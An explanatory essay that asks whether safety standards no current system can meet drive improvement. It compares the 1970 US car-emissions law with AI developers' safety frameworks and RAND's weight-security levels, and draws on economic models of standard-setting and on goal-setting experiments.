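# Do safety standards that no current system meets drive improvement or get ignored?

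## What it means for a standard to be out of reach

A safety standard is a requirement that a product, process or organisation must meet to count as safe enough. Most standards codify what the better products already do, so that the rest have to catch up. A smaller number set requirements that nothing on the market meets. Supporters of such standards expect them to drive improvement across an industry, because a firm that has to reach a target will look for a way to do it. Critics expect firms to stall, lobby for a weaker rule, find a loophole or carry on as before. All of these outcomes have occurred, so the question is when to expect each one.

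The best-known case is *Public Law 91-604* (1970), which the US Congress passed that December. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by at least 90 per cent by model year 1975, and nitrogen oxides by the same proportion a year later. It was not clear at the time how anyone would do this, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Carmakers eventually met the standards, but after the original deadlines.

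In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, promised to adopt stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. In February 2026 it concluded that one company might be unable to put the strictest of these in place alone, and it changed its most ambitious requirements into recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). To show the scale of the problem, it cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, defined a top level of protection against the theft of AI models and stated that achieving it was "currently not possible" (RAND, 2024).

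### Unmet standards and the forms they take

An unmet standard is a requirement that no existing system satisfies when the standard is published. A test that one product in fifty passes does not qualify, because that product proves the test can be passed, and the makers of the other forty-nine have a problem of cost or effort. Tests that most products fail are similar enough to provide some evidence about unmet standards, but they involve less uncertainty.

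The form of a standard determines what a firm loses by missing it, and binding law carries the heaviest penalties. Under the 1970 Act, a manufacturer could not sell a new car without a certificate of conformity and faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold in breach. Lawyers call a law technology-forcing when it requires more than current technology can achieve, so that firms must develop the means to comply. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in *Union Electric v. EPA*, a 1976 decision on state air-quality plans, and accepted that a state could choose to force technology and "lose a certain industry if attainment is not possible".

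An out-of-reach certification tier puts less pressure on firms because they choose whether to enter the scheme. An inspector checks those that do, and a firm that cannot reach the top tier can apply for a lower one or switch to another scheme. Forestry labels and computer-security ratings have worked this way.

Public test grades come from an outside tester, who publishes them and leaves buyers to draw their own conclusions. The AILuminate benchmark for chatbots, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has five grades. Four compare a chatbot with a reference system, while the top one, "Excellent", is a fixed ideal of fewer than 0.1 per cent violating responses. Some system can usually earn a grade defined relative to an existing one, but a fixed ideal can go unmet for years.

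A company commitment is a promise a firm makes about its own conduct. The firm usually judges whether it has kept the promise and can rewrite it, so breaking it mainly damages the firm's reputation. A recommendation binds nobody. RAND described its security levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

Requirements also move from one form to another. Before 2026, Anthropic had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead has a table that lists the company's own plans separately from its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations." In the other direction, California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it, which gives some legal force to what used to be a promise.

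### Safety frameworks, security levels and jailbreaks

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each model is stored as a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing power, but RAND estimated in 2024 that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Anyone who copies the weights therefore avoids the cost of training and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

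Besides theft, the other route to misuse is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training models to decline such requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that scan what users type and what the model produces.

Most large developers now describe these defences in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

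These frameworks require a company to have a particular set of safeguards running if a model reaches a given capability threshold. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first of them, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. The original policy called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not have the next level ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It now uses "ASL" only for safeguards already in force.

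If-then commitments tend to produce unmet standards because the "then" half applies to models that nobody has built. Carmakers in 1970 had a fixed deadline, but an AI developer has to test its own model to find out whether its deadline has arrived. Anthropic reported that some of its models had approached thresholds and that it could not determine from its tests whether they had crossed them.

RAND's scale, SL1 to SL5, is separate from the ASLs and covers only the theft of weights. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker.

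| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
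| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

SL5 is harder to test for than a car exhaust limit, which a laboratory can check by measurement. Nobody can arrange a real top-priority operation by a major intelligence service to test a system's defences, so a claim to have reached SL5 would rest heavily on expert judgement, and the experts disagree. Some of those RAND interviewed thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, which would mean the goal of SL5 is already within reach. Others thought that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to the strongest states, in which case no amount of engineering would achieve it.

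### Three distances

Standards can be out of reach to very different degrees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into specific requirements, with the aim of making that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft includes examples of three different degrees.

AI companies could meet some of the draft's requirements with known methods that they have not yet applied. For example, the draft calls for facilities that follow parts of ICD 705, the construction rules for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence, with double-door entrances and shielding against stray radio emissions. Builders know how to make these facilities, and the obstacles are money, lead time and the inconvenience of working there.

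Other requirements are achievable only with new technology. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical possession of the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the neighbouring processor, and that commercial chipmakers do not plan for physical attack. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows a way to avoid having to trust that processor, but such features take years to reach a product. The National Research Council described this situation when it defined technology-forcing standards as those that rely on means not yet in wide commercial use but shown to work in an experiment or a pilot.

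The third distance is the hardest to plan for, because nobody knows whether the requirement is achievable. Data from outside can carry hidden attacks that corrupt a model during training or use. Detecting these attacks reliably is an unsolved research problem, and Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure the necessary breakthroughs will come. They therefore require steps a company can take today: quarantining incoming data, having people and software review it, and funding research. That is a sensible way to write the rule, but a company could comply in full while the danger remained.

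Often no one can tell these distances apart in advance. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor of the 1970 Act, accepted that Congress might be asking industries for what "seems to be impossible at the present time". The car limits turned out to need only new technology. The people best able to judge are usually engineers at the firms that will have to pay, and those firms have a reason to exaggerate the distance.

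How far out of reach a standard is also depends on who is trying to meet it. RAND expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach SL5. When vetting staff, for example, a private employer can interview references but may not be able to match a government security clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough. More effort by the company may change very little for a requirement like that.

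### What can happen to an unmet standard

Six outcomes cover most of the histories.

- Met on time: products satisfy the requirement by the original deadline.
- Met late: products satisfy it at its original strength, but after that deadline.
- Relaxed: those in charge lower the bar, narrow the scope, postpone the date or turn an obligation into advice.
- Gamed: firms pass the test or meet the letter of the rule without delivering the safety behind it.
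- Displaced by a rival standard: firms adopt a competing standard, usually an easier one, in place of the strict one.
- Ignored: firms carry on as before.

One standard can have several of these outcomes. The government postponed the car limits and the industry met them afterwards, so they count as both relaxed and met late. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The following February, it turned its more distant requirements into recommendations. Calling either case simply a success or a failure would leave out most of what happened.

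The outcome for the standard is also a different matter from the outcome for safety. A carmaker that aims at a 90 per cent cut and manages 80 has failed, and the air is much cleaner. A chatbot developer that trains its model on a benchmark's own questions might earn a high grade with little change in how the model treats real users. (MLCommons keeps half of its test prompts private, which makes this harder.)

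### The missing comparison

To show that a standard caused an improvement, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the standard, which nobody can observe. Improvement after a standard appears is weak evidence by itself, because products tend to get better anyway and companies face pressure from customers, lawsuits, insurers and other laws at the same time. Officials and companies may also pick targets that they privately expect somebody to reach, in which case the standard reflected progress they already expected and did little to cause it.

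Anthropic says its RSP drove it to build better classifiers against weapons-related content and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The claim about classifiers deserves some weight, since a company has access to its own reasons, but Anthropic is assessing its own policy and had commercial grounds for building such filters anyway. The claim about rivals is weaker. METR had introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, before any company adopted one, so the rivals may have been responding to the same proposal. Many of the later frameworks also followed a promise that sixteen companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic's example may well have mattered, but the sequence of events is not enough to determine how much.

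Better comparisons include similar firms outside the standard's scope, sudden changes around a deadline, and internal records of why managers decided as they did. Even a promising comparison can mislead. According to the National Research Council, European regulators required new emission controls only after these had succeeded on the American market. Because Europe was benefiting from the results of American technology-forcing, using it as a control group reveals more about timing than about what would have happened if no government had forced the technology.

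Some kinds of evidence handle this problem better than others. Economic models show what firms would do under given costs and penalties, but not how often real firms face those conditions. Experiments can randomly assign impossible goals to some people and easier ones to others, which makes the comparison sound, but the subjects are individuals rather than corporations with lawyers. Histories of car regulation cover real firms, large sums and decades of results, but there is no unregulated version of the industry to compare them with. Repeated public tests can reveal both progress and gaming across many products, and certification schemes with competitors show what firms choose when an easier label is available. The record of the AI companies bears most directly on AI, but it starts only in September 2023 and depends heavily on what a dozen or so companies have published about themselves.

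## What economic theory predicts

Economists usually assume that a firm decides whether to meet a standard by comparing the cost of meeting it with the benefit. Four models apply this idea to school diplomas, car emissions, technical endorsements and eco-labels. Together they explain most of what can happen to an unmet standard, though they make opposite predictions on some points.

In a simple model, a firm works toward a safety standard it doesn't yet meet only if certification is worth more than the cost of complying. Suppose the firm starts at a safety level of zero and raising safety to level x costs x squared, so each step costs more than the last. Certification brings in 25 in extra sales. If the standard is set at 4, the firm spends 16 to gain 25, for a net gain of 9. If it is set at 6, the firm would have to spend 36 to gain 25, so it stays at zero. The firm meets neither standard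 at first, but only the lower one makes it safer. The firm breaks even at a standard of 5, where the cost equals the gain.

### Who tries and who gives up

*A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (Costrell, 1994) applies this reasoning to American high schools. Students in the model want free time and future earnings. Employers see only whether an applicant has a diploma, so a student who beats the pass mark earns no more than one who just meets it, and a student who narrowly misses it earns no more than one who fails badly. Each student therefore has a highest standard worth meeting. Raising the standard makes the student work harder up to that point, but beyond it the student stops trying.

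Whoever sets the standard has to weigh one effect against the other. For a policymaker who wants the highest total income, the best standard s satisfies

1 − F(s) = f(s) × (s − y₀)

The left side is the share of students who still meet the standard, each of whom would become a little more productive if it rose. On the right, f(s) is the density of students on the point of giving up, and s − y₀ is the productivity lost when one of them does. If the standard is above everyone's limit, nobody makes any effort at all. (A graduate's wage in the model rises with the standard, whereas the certificate in the example is always worth 25. That softens the drop-off but does not remove it.)

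Suppose the firm in the example has two competitors, one that can improve at half its cost and one that pays double. If the bar is set at 3, all three firms meet it, for a total improvement of 9. At 4, the firm with the highest costs drops out and the total falls to 8. At 6, only the firm with the lowest costs is left, and the total is 6, even though that firm improves twice as much as it did at 3. Whether the higher bar is worse overall depends on the type of harm. Pollution adds up across cars, so the total is a fair measure. If a single weak product can do most of the damage, the dropouts matter more than the total suggests. Similarly, Costrell found that policymakers who care more about the worst-off set lower standards.

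Theorists disagree about whether a high standard hurts those who miss it. *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings* (Betts, 1998) presents a model in which stricter standards can raise the earnings of both the most and the least able workers. Under a stricter standard, some fairly able people no longer earn a diploma, so employers think better of the group without one. An out-of-reach safety grade could work similarly, since buyers will not hold a missing grade against a product if its best competitors also lack it. That would protect sales but weaken the incentive to improve.

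Betts and Costrell give two reasons why failure rates rise when a standard is raised. Some of the new failures come from sorting, where people are relabeled without having changed, and others come from reduced effort. A chatbot that fails a new top grade is no less safe than it was the day before, so the failure rate alone is very weak evidence of harm.

### Paying for each step

By rewarding partial progress, a standard-setter can give firms a reason to improve even when the top grade is out of reach. Suppose reaching safety level x costs a firm x², and buyers pay it 6 for every unit of safety. The firm keeps improving until the next small step would cost more than it earns, which happens at x = 3, where it has earned 18 and spent 9. It still improves by 3 if the top grade is set at 10.

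| Cost of raising safety by x | Bar at 3 | Bar at 4 | Bar at 6 | Graded, 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of x squared | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| x squared | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Twice x squared | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total improvement | 9 | 8 | 6 | 10.5 |

Compared with a bar at 4, graded rewards get more from the firm with the lowest costs and the firm with the highest, but less from the firm in the middle. Costrell reached the same result for students when employers can see exactly how much each one has learned. The best students work harder because extra effort is now rewarded, and the weakest make some effort instead of none, but students who had been barely passing work less.

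Pass-or-fail standards therefore work best when firms are alike and the standard-setter knows their costs. A standard just under 5 gets almost 5 from the middle firm, compared with 3 under graded rewards. Graded rewards are safer when firms differ widely or the standard-setter is guessing at their costs. Nobody knows what it costs to meet a requirement that no product has met, which favours graded rewards for such requirements in particular.

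However, when some firms can improve cheaply and others cannot, grades can lead the capable firms to settle for a lower tier (Fischer and Lyon, 2016, *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*). If the certifier in the example keeps its bar at 4 and adds a second tier at 2 worth 15, the firm nets 11 from the lower tier and 9 from the higher one, so it chooses the lower. To prevent this, the certifier has to set the tiers at different levels than it otherwise would. Fischer and Lyon conclude that a single pass mark is sometimes better even for a certifier that cares only about the environment.

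### Whether the government will enforce its own rule

A law replaces the reward with a penalty. Suppose the fine for missing the bar is 40. A firm complies only if meeting the bar costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Meeting a bar at 6 costs 36, so the firm complies only if enforcement is at least 90 per cent likely. Meeting a bar at 4 costs 16, so a 40 per cent chance is enough. At 7 the cost is 49, and the firm would rather pay the fine even if enforcement were certain.

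That calculation treats the chance of enforcement as fixed, but firms can change it. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit 1988) starts from the timing of car laws. Congress sets a standard years before it takes effect, which gives carmakers time for research. Just before the deadline, the government decides whether to keep or relax the standard, and the firms then rush to finish whatever work remains.

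Kleit assumes that early research and late changes each cost more per unit as a firm does more of them, so the cheapest plan is to do some of each. For example, suppose the standard requires 4 units of safety and society values each unit at 4. A firm that does two units early and two late spends 4 + 4 = 8. A firm that does nothing early must do all four units late, which costs 16. Enforcing the standard at that point would bring society benefits of 16, for no net gain. Relaxing the standard to 2 would bring benefits of 8 at a cost of 4. A government that weighs costs against benefits will therefore relax it, and the firm will have spent 4 instead of 8. Since the firm can foresee this, it does no early research.

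Economists call such a rule time-inconsistent because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one when it is time to enforce it. A threat to enforce the rule is credible only if decision-makers will prefer enforcement at that point.

Kleit finds two things that can make the threat to enforce such a standard credible. One is a divided government. The agency always wants to enforce the rule, because the congressional committee that championed the law also oversees the agency's budget. The president cares about the cost to the whole country and would relax the rule, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency, and firms do not know whether that is the case. The other is the government's concern for its reputation. If a president grants relief once, firms learn that relief is available and do no early research for the next deadline.

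Under these conditions a firm either does all of the early research or falls far short. Falling slightly short is the worst choice, because the government will enforce the standard against a firm that is close to meeting it. A firm that wants relief from the standard has to be so far behind that enforcement would look unreasonable.

Kleit also calculated how firm the threat has to be. When early and late work cost the same and the government cares almost as much about the next period as about this one, the standard holds only if the chance of having a president who can overrule the agency is at most 54.5 per cent. If the government cares much less about the future, as it might just before an election, the limit falls to 20 per cent. Kleit concluded that a government may need to be "less 'reasonable'" to make its threats work. However, an agency that never backs down will also enforce rules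 that really are impossible to meet.

Firms may also hold back research because they fear a stricter rule, not because they hope for a weaker one as Kleit's firms do. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, studied this ratchet effect, in which a company that reveals how much it can do receives a tougher target next time.

A threat of regulation can work without being certain. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* examines a government that might regulate but has not yet done so. In some settings, its best policy is to regulate with a probability above zero but below one. This threat is credible because, unlike in Kleit's case, the government has not promised anything it would later regret carrying out.

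### Choosing the certifier

When certification is voluntary, a firm can also choose its certifier. Forum shopping means choosing the one most likely to give a verdict that helps the firm. A certifier that approves everything is no help, because its approval persuades nobody.

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how the owner of a technology chooses a certifier. Certifiers can differ in how much they favour owners or users. The chosen certifier examines the technology, learns something about its quality that users cannot see, and endorses it or refuses. Users then decide whether to adopt it. The owner can also make concessions to users, such as free patent licences. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval is more persuasive.

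Suppose hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and users adopt a product if its known strength plus its expected hidden quality is at least zero. Users will adopt a product with a known strength of −2 only if approval implies an average hidden quality of at least 2. A lenient certifier that passes any product with hidden quality above −6 meets that requirement, and the product has an 80 per cent chance of approval. A product with a known strength of −5 needs an average of 5, so its owner must use a stricter certifier that passes only products with hidden quality above zero, and the chance of approval falls to 50 per cent. Products with greater known strength can therefore use more lenient certifiers and make fewer concessions.

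The value of a rival certificate depends partly on how much buyers trust it. In the example, a rival standard set at 2 costs the firm 4 to meet. If buyers trust the certificate enough to make it worth 12, the firm nets 8, which is less than the 9 it gets from the strict certificate set at 4, so it keeps the strict one. If the rival certificate is worth 15, the firm nets 11 and switches. The firm can still afford the strict standard, which hasn't changed, but buyers see too little difference between the two labels to make the strict one more profitable.

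*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) tests parts of the theory using the rules of nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. Bodies that leaned towards technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, as the model predicts. Such bodies were also more common in mature fields, where the researchers expected proposals to be stronger. The data cover patent rules and only bodies that had survived, so they offer limited support for claims about safety labels. According to the paper, the pattern can also weaken or reverse when there are few certifiers to choose from.

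In their working paper *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a proposal is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the proposal is very attractive. These findings depend on users understanding how lenient each certifier is. The analysis also leaves out people who neither choose nor use the product, whom many safety standards exist to protect.

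Records of which certificates firms hold can mislead readers about how firms choose certifiers. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies sellers who fail with one certifier and move down to a less demanding one. Certifiers often keep rejections secret, partly because applicants want to avoid the stigma, so an outsider who sees a company with an easy certificate cannot tell whether it tried for the strict one first.

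### An easier label beside a strict one

The owners of rival labels change them in response to each other. Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, modelled two labels, partly with forest labels in mind. One belongs to an environmental group that wants the largest total improvement, and the other to a trade association that wants the highest profits for its industry. They assumed that firms differ in their costs and that buyers will pay more for greener products but need a label to recognise them. They also assumed that both labels are accurate and that buyers understand them perfectly.

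If only one label exists, the environmental group sets a stricter standard than the industry would, under most common assumptions about how costs vary. When both exist, the industry makes its label weaker than it would have been alone, a result that held in every simulation Fischer and Lyon ran. The firms that can improve most cheaply have already gone to the strict label, so the industry designs its label for the rest. The environmental group may respond by tightening or loosening its standard.

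In one of Fischer and Lyon's cases, the group's label is at first the only one, with a standard of 9 that about 16 per cent of firms meet. Industry then introduces a label with a standard of about 1.5. The group's standard stays at 9, but only 8 per cent of firms still meet it, while 42 per cent take the easier label. Total improvement does not change, because the gains from firms that had previously done nothing equal the losses from firms that switched to the easier label.

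Whether adding an easier label alongside a strict one helps or harms depends on how much firms' costs of improving vary. In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, the second label tended to help when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not, because most firms would not have adopted the strict label anyway. It did harm when firms' costs were similar or mostly low. Fischer and Lyon suggest that an easier label may therefore be useful in an industry's early years but damaging later, once more firms could meet the strict standard.

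The running example gives the same result for an unmet standard. With the strict standard at 6, the firm does nothing. A rival label at 2, worth 12 to the firm, gives it a net gain of 8, and safety rises from zero to 2. If the strict standard is instead at 4 and the rival label is worth 15, the firm chooses the rival label and safety falls from 4 to 2. When the strict standard is out of reach, firms that use a weak label would not otherwise have met it, though critics of weak labels often assume they would.

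The result is less encouraging when both sides offer labels with several tiers. Fischer and Lyon found that this competition always produces less environmental protection than the environmental group's labels would alone. Tiers help a single standard-setter deal with varied firms, but a rival that also has tiers can compete for firms at every level.

Safety standards would work less well if buyers could not tell one safety label from another. Costrell considered the same problem in schools, where districts set their own diploma standards and employers base pay partly on the average graduate across districts. A strict district's graduates then receive only part of the benefit of their extra work, so the district has less reason to raise its standard, and more of its students give up when it does.

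### What the models leave out

All four models assume that firms know what an improvement will cost. When no current system meets a standard, firms often do not know, and they do research partly to find out. Suppose research has an even chance of halving the firm's costs, and a certificate is worth 25. If the standard is set at 4, the research is worth 4 to the firm, because it has an even chance of saving 8. At 5.5, a standard the firm cannot afford to meet today, the research is worth about 4.9. At 6 it is worth 3.5, and at 7 almost nothing. A standard slightly out of reach can therefore lead to more research than one the firm can easily meet, but the effect fades quickly as the standard rises.

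Enforcement changes this result a great deal. If the legal bar is 6 and a firm that misses it is certain to be fined 40, the same research is worth 9 to the firm. If the fine is only 50 per cent likely, the research is worth 1. This is the best theoretical argument for technology-forcing laws, but it holds only when firms believe the law will be enforced.

The models also leave out suppliers. A company that sells safety equipment profits from a strict rule, so it has a reason to prove that the rule is achievable and to lobby against delay. If a supplier could bring the firm to 6 at a cost of 30 instead of 36, the chance of enforcement needed to make the firm comply would fall from 90 to 75 per cent. Suppliers would also give the government information that doesn't come from the firms seeking relief.

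Kleit includes the government's reputation, but none of the models includes a firm's reputation for keeping its own promises. If abandoning a public promise to reach 6 would cost a firm 12 in lost trust, the firm would keep the promise even at a net loss of 11. A firm that foresaw this would have promised less, or worded the promise so that it could change it. In the models, the cost of keeping a promise also doesn't depend on whether competitors make the same effort, though that dependence was central to Anthropic's argument for changing its policy in 2026.

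These models also leave out gaming, because they assume that certificates reflect real quality. If the firm could pass a test set at 6 by spending 20 on tricks that add no safety, it would net 5 from a standard it would otherwise have given up on. Higher standards make tricks more tempting, because they raise the cost of honest compliance but may not raise the cost of the tricks.

### Telling the models apart

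Lerner and Tirole disagree most clearly with Fischer and Lyon about which firms choose the easier label. Lerner and Tirole predict that owners of attractive products will, because they don't need a strict certifier to win users over, while Fischer and Lyon predict that firms with high costs will. The predictions differ because Lerner and Tirole assume that buyers can see part of a product's strength, whereas Fischer and Lyon assume that buyers depend entirely on the label. If well-known market leaders take the easy label although they could afford the strict one, Lerner and Tirole's forum shopping is the better explanation. If the leaders take the strict label and struggling firms take the easy one, the evidence favours Fischer and Lyon.

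Costrell and Kleit both predict that firms will either meet a standard or miss it by a long way, so a shortage of near misses is consistent with both accounts. The response to a change in enforcement could distinguish them. If research budgets jump when a court ruling or a new agency head makes penalties more likely, firms had been counting on relief. If budgets barely move, meeting the standard probably costs more than any penalty the firms expect. Internal records would help, because a company waiting for relief looks much like one that has given up when seen from outside.

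Researchers could study laws that fix standards many years ahead and don't let regulators tighten them, to learn whether firms hold back research because they hope for relief or because they fear that progress will bring stricter standards. Under such a law, a firm has no reason to hide what it can do, but it may still hope for a delay. If it holds back research anyway, Kleit's explanation, the hope of relief, fits better.

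When an easier label competes with a stricter one, the most useful evidence is where the easier label's members came from. Safety loses when firms leave the stricter scheme to join and gains when firms that had no label join, so total membership isn't enough to determine which effect was larger.

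## Experiments on goals people cannot reach

In the simplest economic model, a firm makes no effort toward a standard that costs more to meet than it is worth. Psychologists have tested a similar prediction on people by assigning them goals at random and measuring what they do.

Most of this research builds on the work of Edwin Locke, an American psychologist who began publishing on goals in the 1960s. He and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory, which holds that specific, difficult goals lead to better performance than easy goals or being told to do one's best. *Toward an Integration of Goal Setting Theory and the Automaticity Model* (Latham, Brcic and Steinhauer, 2017) reports that the core findings come from about 400 studies, with 40,000 participants and 88 tasks.

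A "difficult" goal in this research is usually one that some people can reach. Höpfner, in a 2021 article in *Frontiers in Psychology*, describes a high goal as one that only a certain percentage of people can reach. Researchers often set it at the score that the top tenth of people achieved in a pilot study. Such a goal resembles a test that most products fail. Only experiments with impossible goals match a standard that no current system meets, and there are far fewer of them.

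### Goals beyond a person's ability

Locke (1966), in *The relationship of intentions to level of performance*, found that people achieved more when they aimed higher. When the standards were very hard, people rarely beat them but kept their output high. People who chose their own goals set moderate ones, even when told to do as well as possible, and their performance rose markedly when someone else suggested they aim higher.

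In 1982 Locke published results for goals far beyond what the participants could do. In a dozen earlier studies, as Latham and colleagues describe them, performance had risen in a straight line with the difficulty of the goal until people reached the limit of their ability, where it levelled off. With goals far out of reach, the line became a curve. Strategic Management Insight's *Locke and Latham's Five-Principle Framework for Goal Setting* gives two correlations from Locke's work: 0.82 between goal difficulty and performance when the goals were within people's ability, and 0.11 when they were impossible. (A correlation of 1 would mean that performance rose exactly in line with the goal, and 0 that there was no such link.)

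The second number, a correlation close to zero, means that making an impossible goal even harder did little for performance. It does not mean that people stopped trying, because the correlation would also have been close to zero if everyone with an impossible goal had tried as hard as they could. Accounts differ on whether performance levels off or falls when goals exceed people's ability. Locke's 1966 result fits levelling off.

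If performance does level off when a goal is out of reach, such a goal is less harmful than the economic models imply. One likely reason for the levelling off is that participants have already agreed to spend an hour in the laboratory, so they lose little by trying, whereas a firm that pursues a hopeless target uses money it could have spent on something else.

### When people reject the goal

Whether a harder goal improves performance depends on whether people accept it. Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon found in a 1984 experiment that harder goals improved performance while people accepted them and worsened it once people had rejected them. An impossible goal that people accept may do no more good than a hard one, but one they reject can leave them doing worse than an easy goal would.

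People who give up on an assigned goal usually still aim for something. Locke, Frederick and Buckner assigned people goals ranging from easy to impossible in one trial, then let them choose their own in the next. People tended to choose easier goals after hard ones and harder goals after easy ones, but the assigned goal still strongly influenced their choice. If firms behave similarly, a standard that an industry abandons could still affect what it aims for afterwards, and counting the standards met and missed would not capture that effect.

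Strategic Management Insight reports that people stay more committed to a goal when they believe they can reach it and when they have publicly promised to, because keeping the promise becomes a matter of integrity. Helping to set the goal seems to matter less than one might expect. When Latham and his colleagues held difficulty constant, people who had helped set their goals performed about as well as people who had been given them. This is weak evidence that an industry can take a standard seriously even if it didn't write it.

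Paying people only for reaching a very difficult goal can make them do less, because they see that they won't be paid and lose confidence. This doesn't happen if they are paid for how much they achieve. Costrell's model of graded rewards makes a similar prediction, but in the model people stop because the effort is no longer worthwhile, while in the experiments they also lose confidence.

In *Goal Setting and Task Performance*, Locke, Shaw and colleagues (1980) reviewed the existing research and concluded that goals work best when people have enough ability, get feedback on their progress and accept the goal. A company trying to reach SL5 would find it particularly hard to get feedback, because that level is so hard to test for.

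### Running an airline with a very high profit target

The experiments closest to corporate life used a computer simulation of People Express, a real American airline. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) asked participants to run the airline as a start-up. Each quarter, participants decided on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and how much service to offer. If they bought aircraft faster than they could train staff, service deteriorated and customers left. Each participant or team played three rounds of ten simulated years, and the results come from the third.

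The first study analyzed 39 teams of two or three managers on an executive MBA course. Some teams had a moderate profit goal of $60 million, which half of the pilot participants had reached. The others had a stretch goal of $315 million, which only the top tenth had reached. In the second study, 59 students played alone and earned bonuses for hitting yearly targets.

| Group | Mean profit | Median profit | Standard deviation |
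|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, moderate goal | $120m | $112m | $113m |
| Managers, stretch goal | $144m | $6m | $219m |
| Students, moderate goal | $149m | $138m | $115m |
| Students, stretch goal | $362m | $185m | $527m |

Stretch goals greatly increased the spread of results in both studies. Only 19 per cent of the managers' teams and 13 per cent of the students reached the stretch goal or came close. The differences in mean and median profit were not statistically significant, and Gary and colleagues conclude that stretch goals did not improve performance. But the experiments had so few participants and such varied results that they could easily have missed a large effect in either direction. The evidence that stretch goals increased the spread is much stronger.

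The students also rated their commitment to their goal on a scale from 0 to 10. The two groups gave similar ratings before the first round. By the third, average commitment had fallen from 5.4 to 4.0 among students with stretch goals and risen from 5.8 to 6.1 among those with moderate goals. Students who fell further short in the second round were less committed before the third.

Gary and colleagues used these answers to estimate what the students were really aiming for:

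aim = c × G + (1 − c) × H

Here G is the assigned goal, H is the student's past result and c is commitment, from 0 to 1. If the goal is 800 and the past result is 100, a fully committed student aims for 800, but one with a commitment of 0.4 aims for 0.4 × 800 + 0.6 × 100 = 380. Another poor result lowers both c and H, so the aim falls again.

On this estimate, students with stretch goals had given up on the assigned goal by the last round and were aiming 47 per cent below it, while those with moderate goals were aiming 18 per cent below theirs. But the students with stretch goals were still aiming much higher, for $438 million compared with $117 million.

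Students with stretch goals also took more risks. They more often changed a decision by over 30 per cent from one quarter to the next, while small adjustments were equally common in both groups. A few found a strategy that worked extremely well. Others kept switching between strategies that didn't work, and some came so close to bankruptcy that they focused on survival and stopped looking for a better strategy.

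Whether that pattern is acceptable in safety depends on whether firms can share a solution. Gary and colleagues compare stretch goals to venture capital, where a few big winners can pay for many losses. Similarly, if one company finds a way to protect model weights and the others can copy or buy it, the failures matter little. But a goal that produces one excellent result and several poor ones is a bad choice if every company has to solve the problem separately and a single theft could do most of the damage.

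The simulation also gives a reason to distrust success stories. The top fifth of students with stretch goals made an average of $953 million, while the rest made $120 million. A business writer who interviewed only the top fifth would conclude that stretch goals work very well. Gary and colleagues say the best-known cases in favour of stretch goals were chosen this way, after the companies had succeeded. Famous safety laws could also have been chosen as examples because they succeeded.

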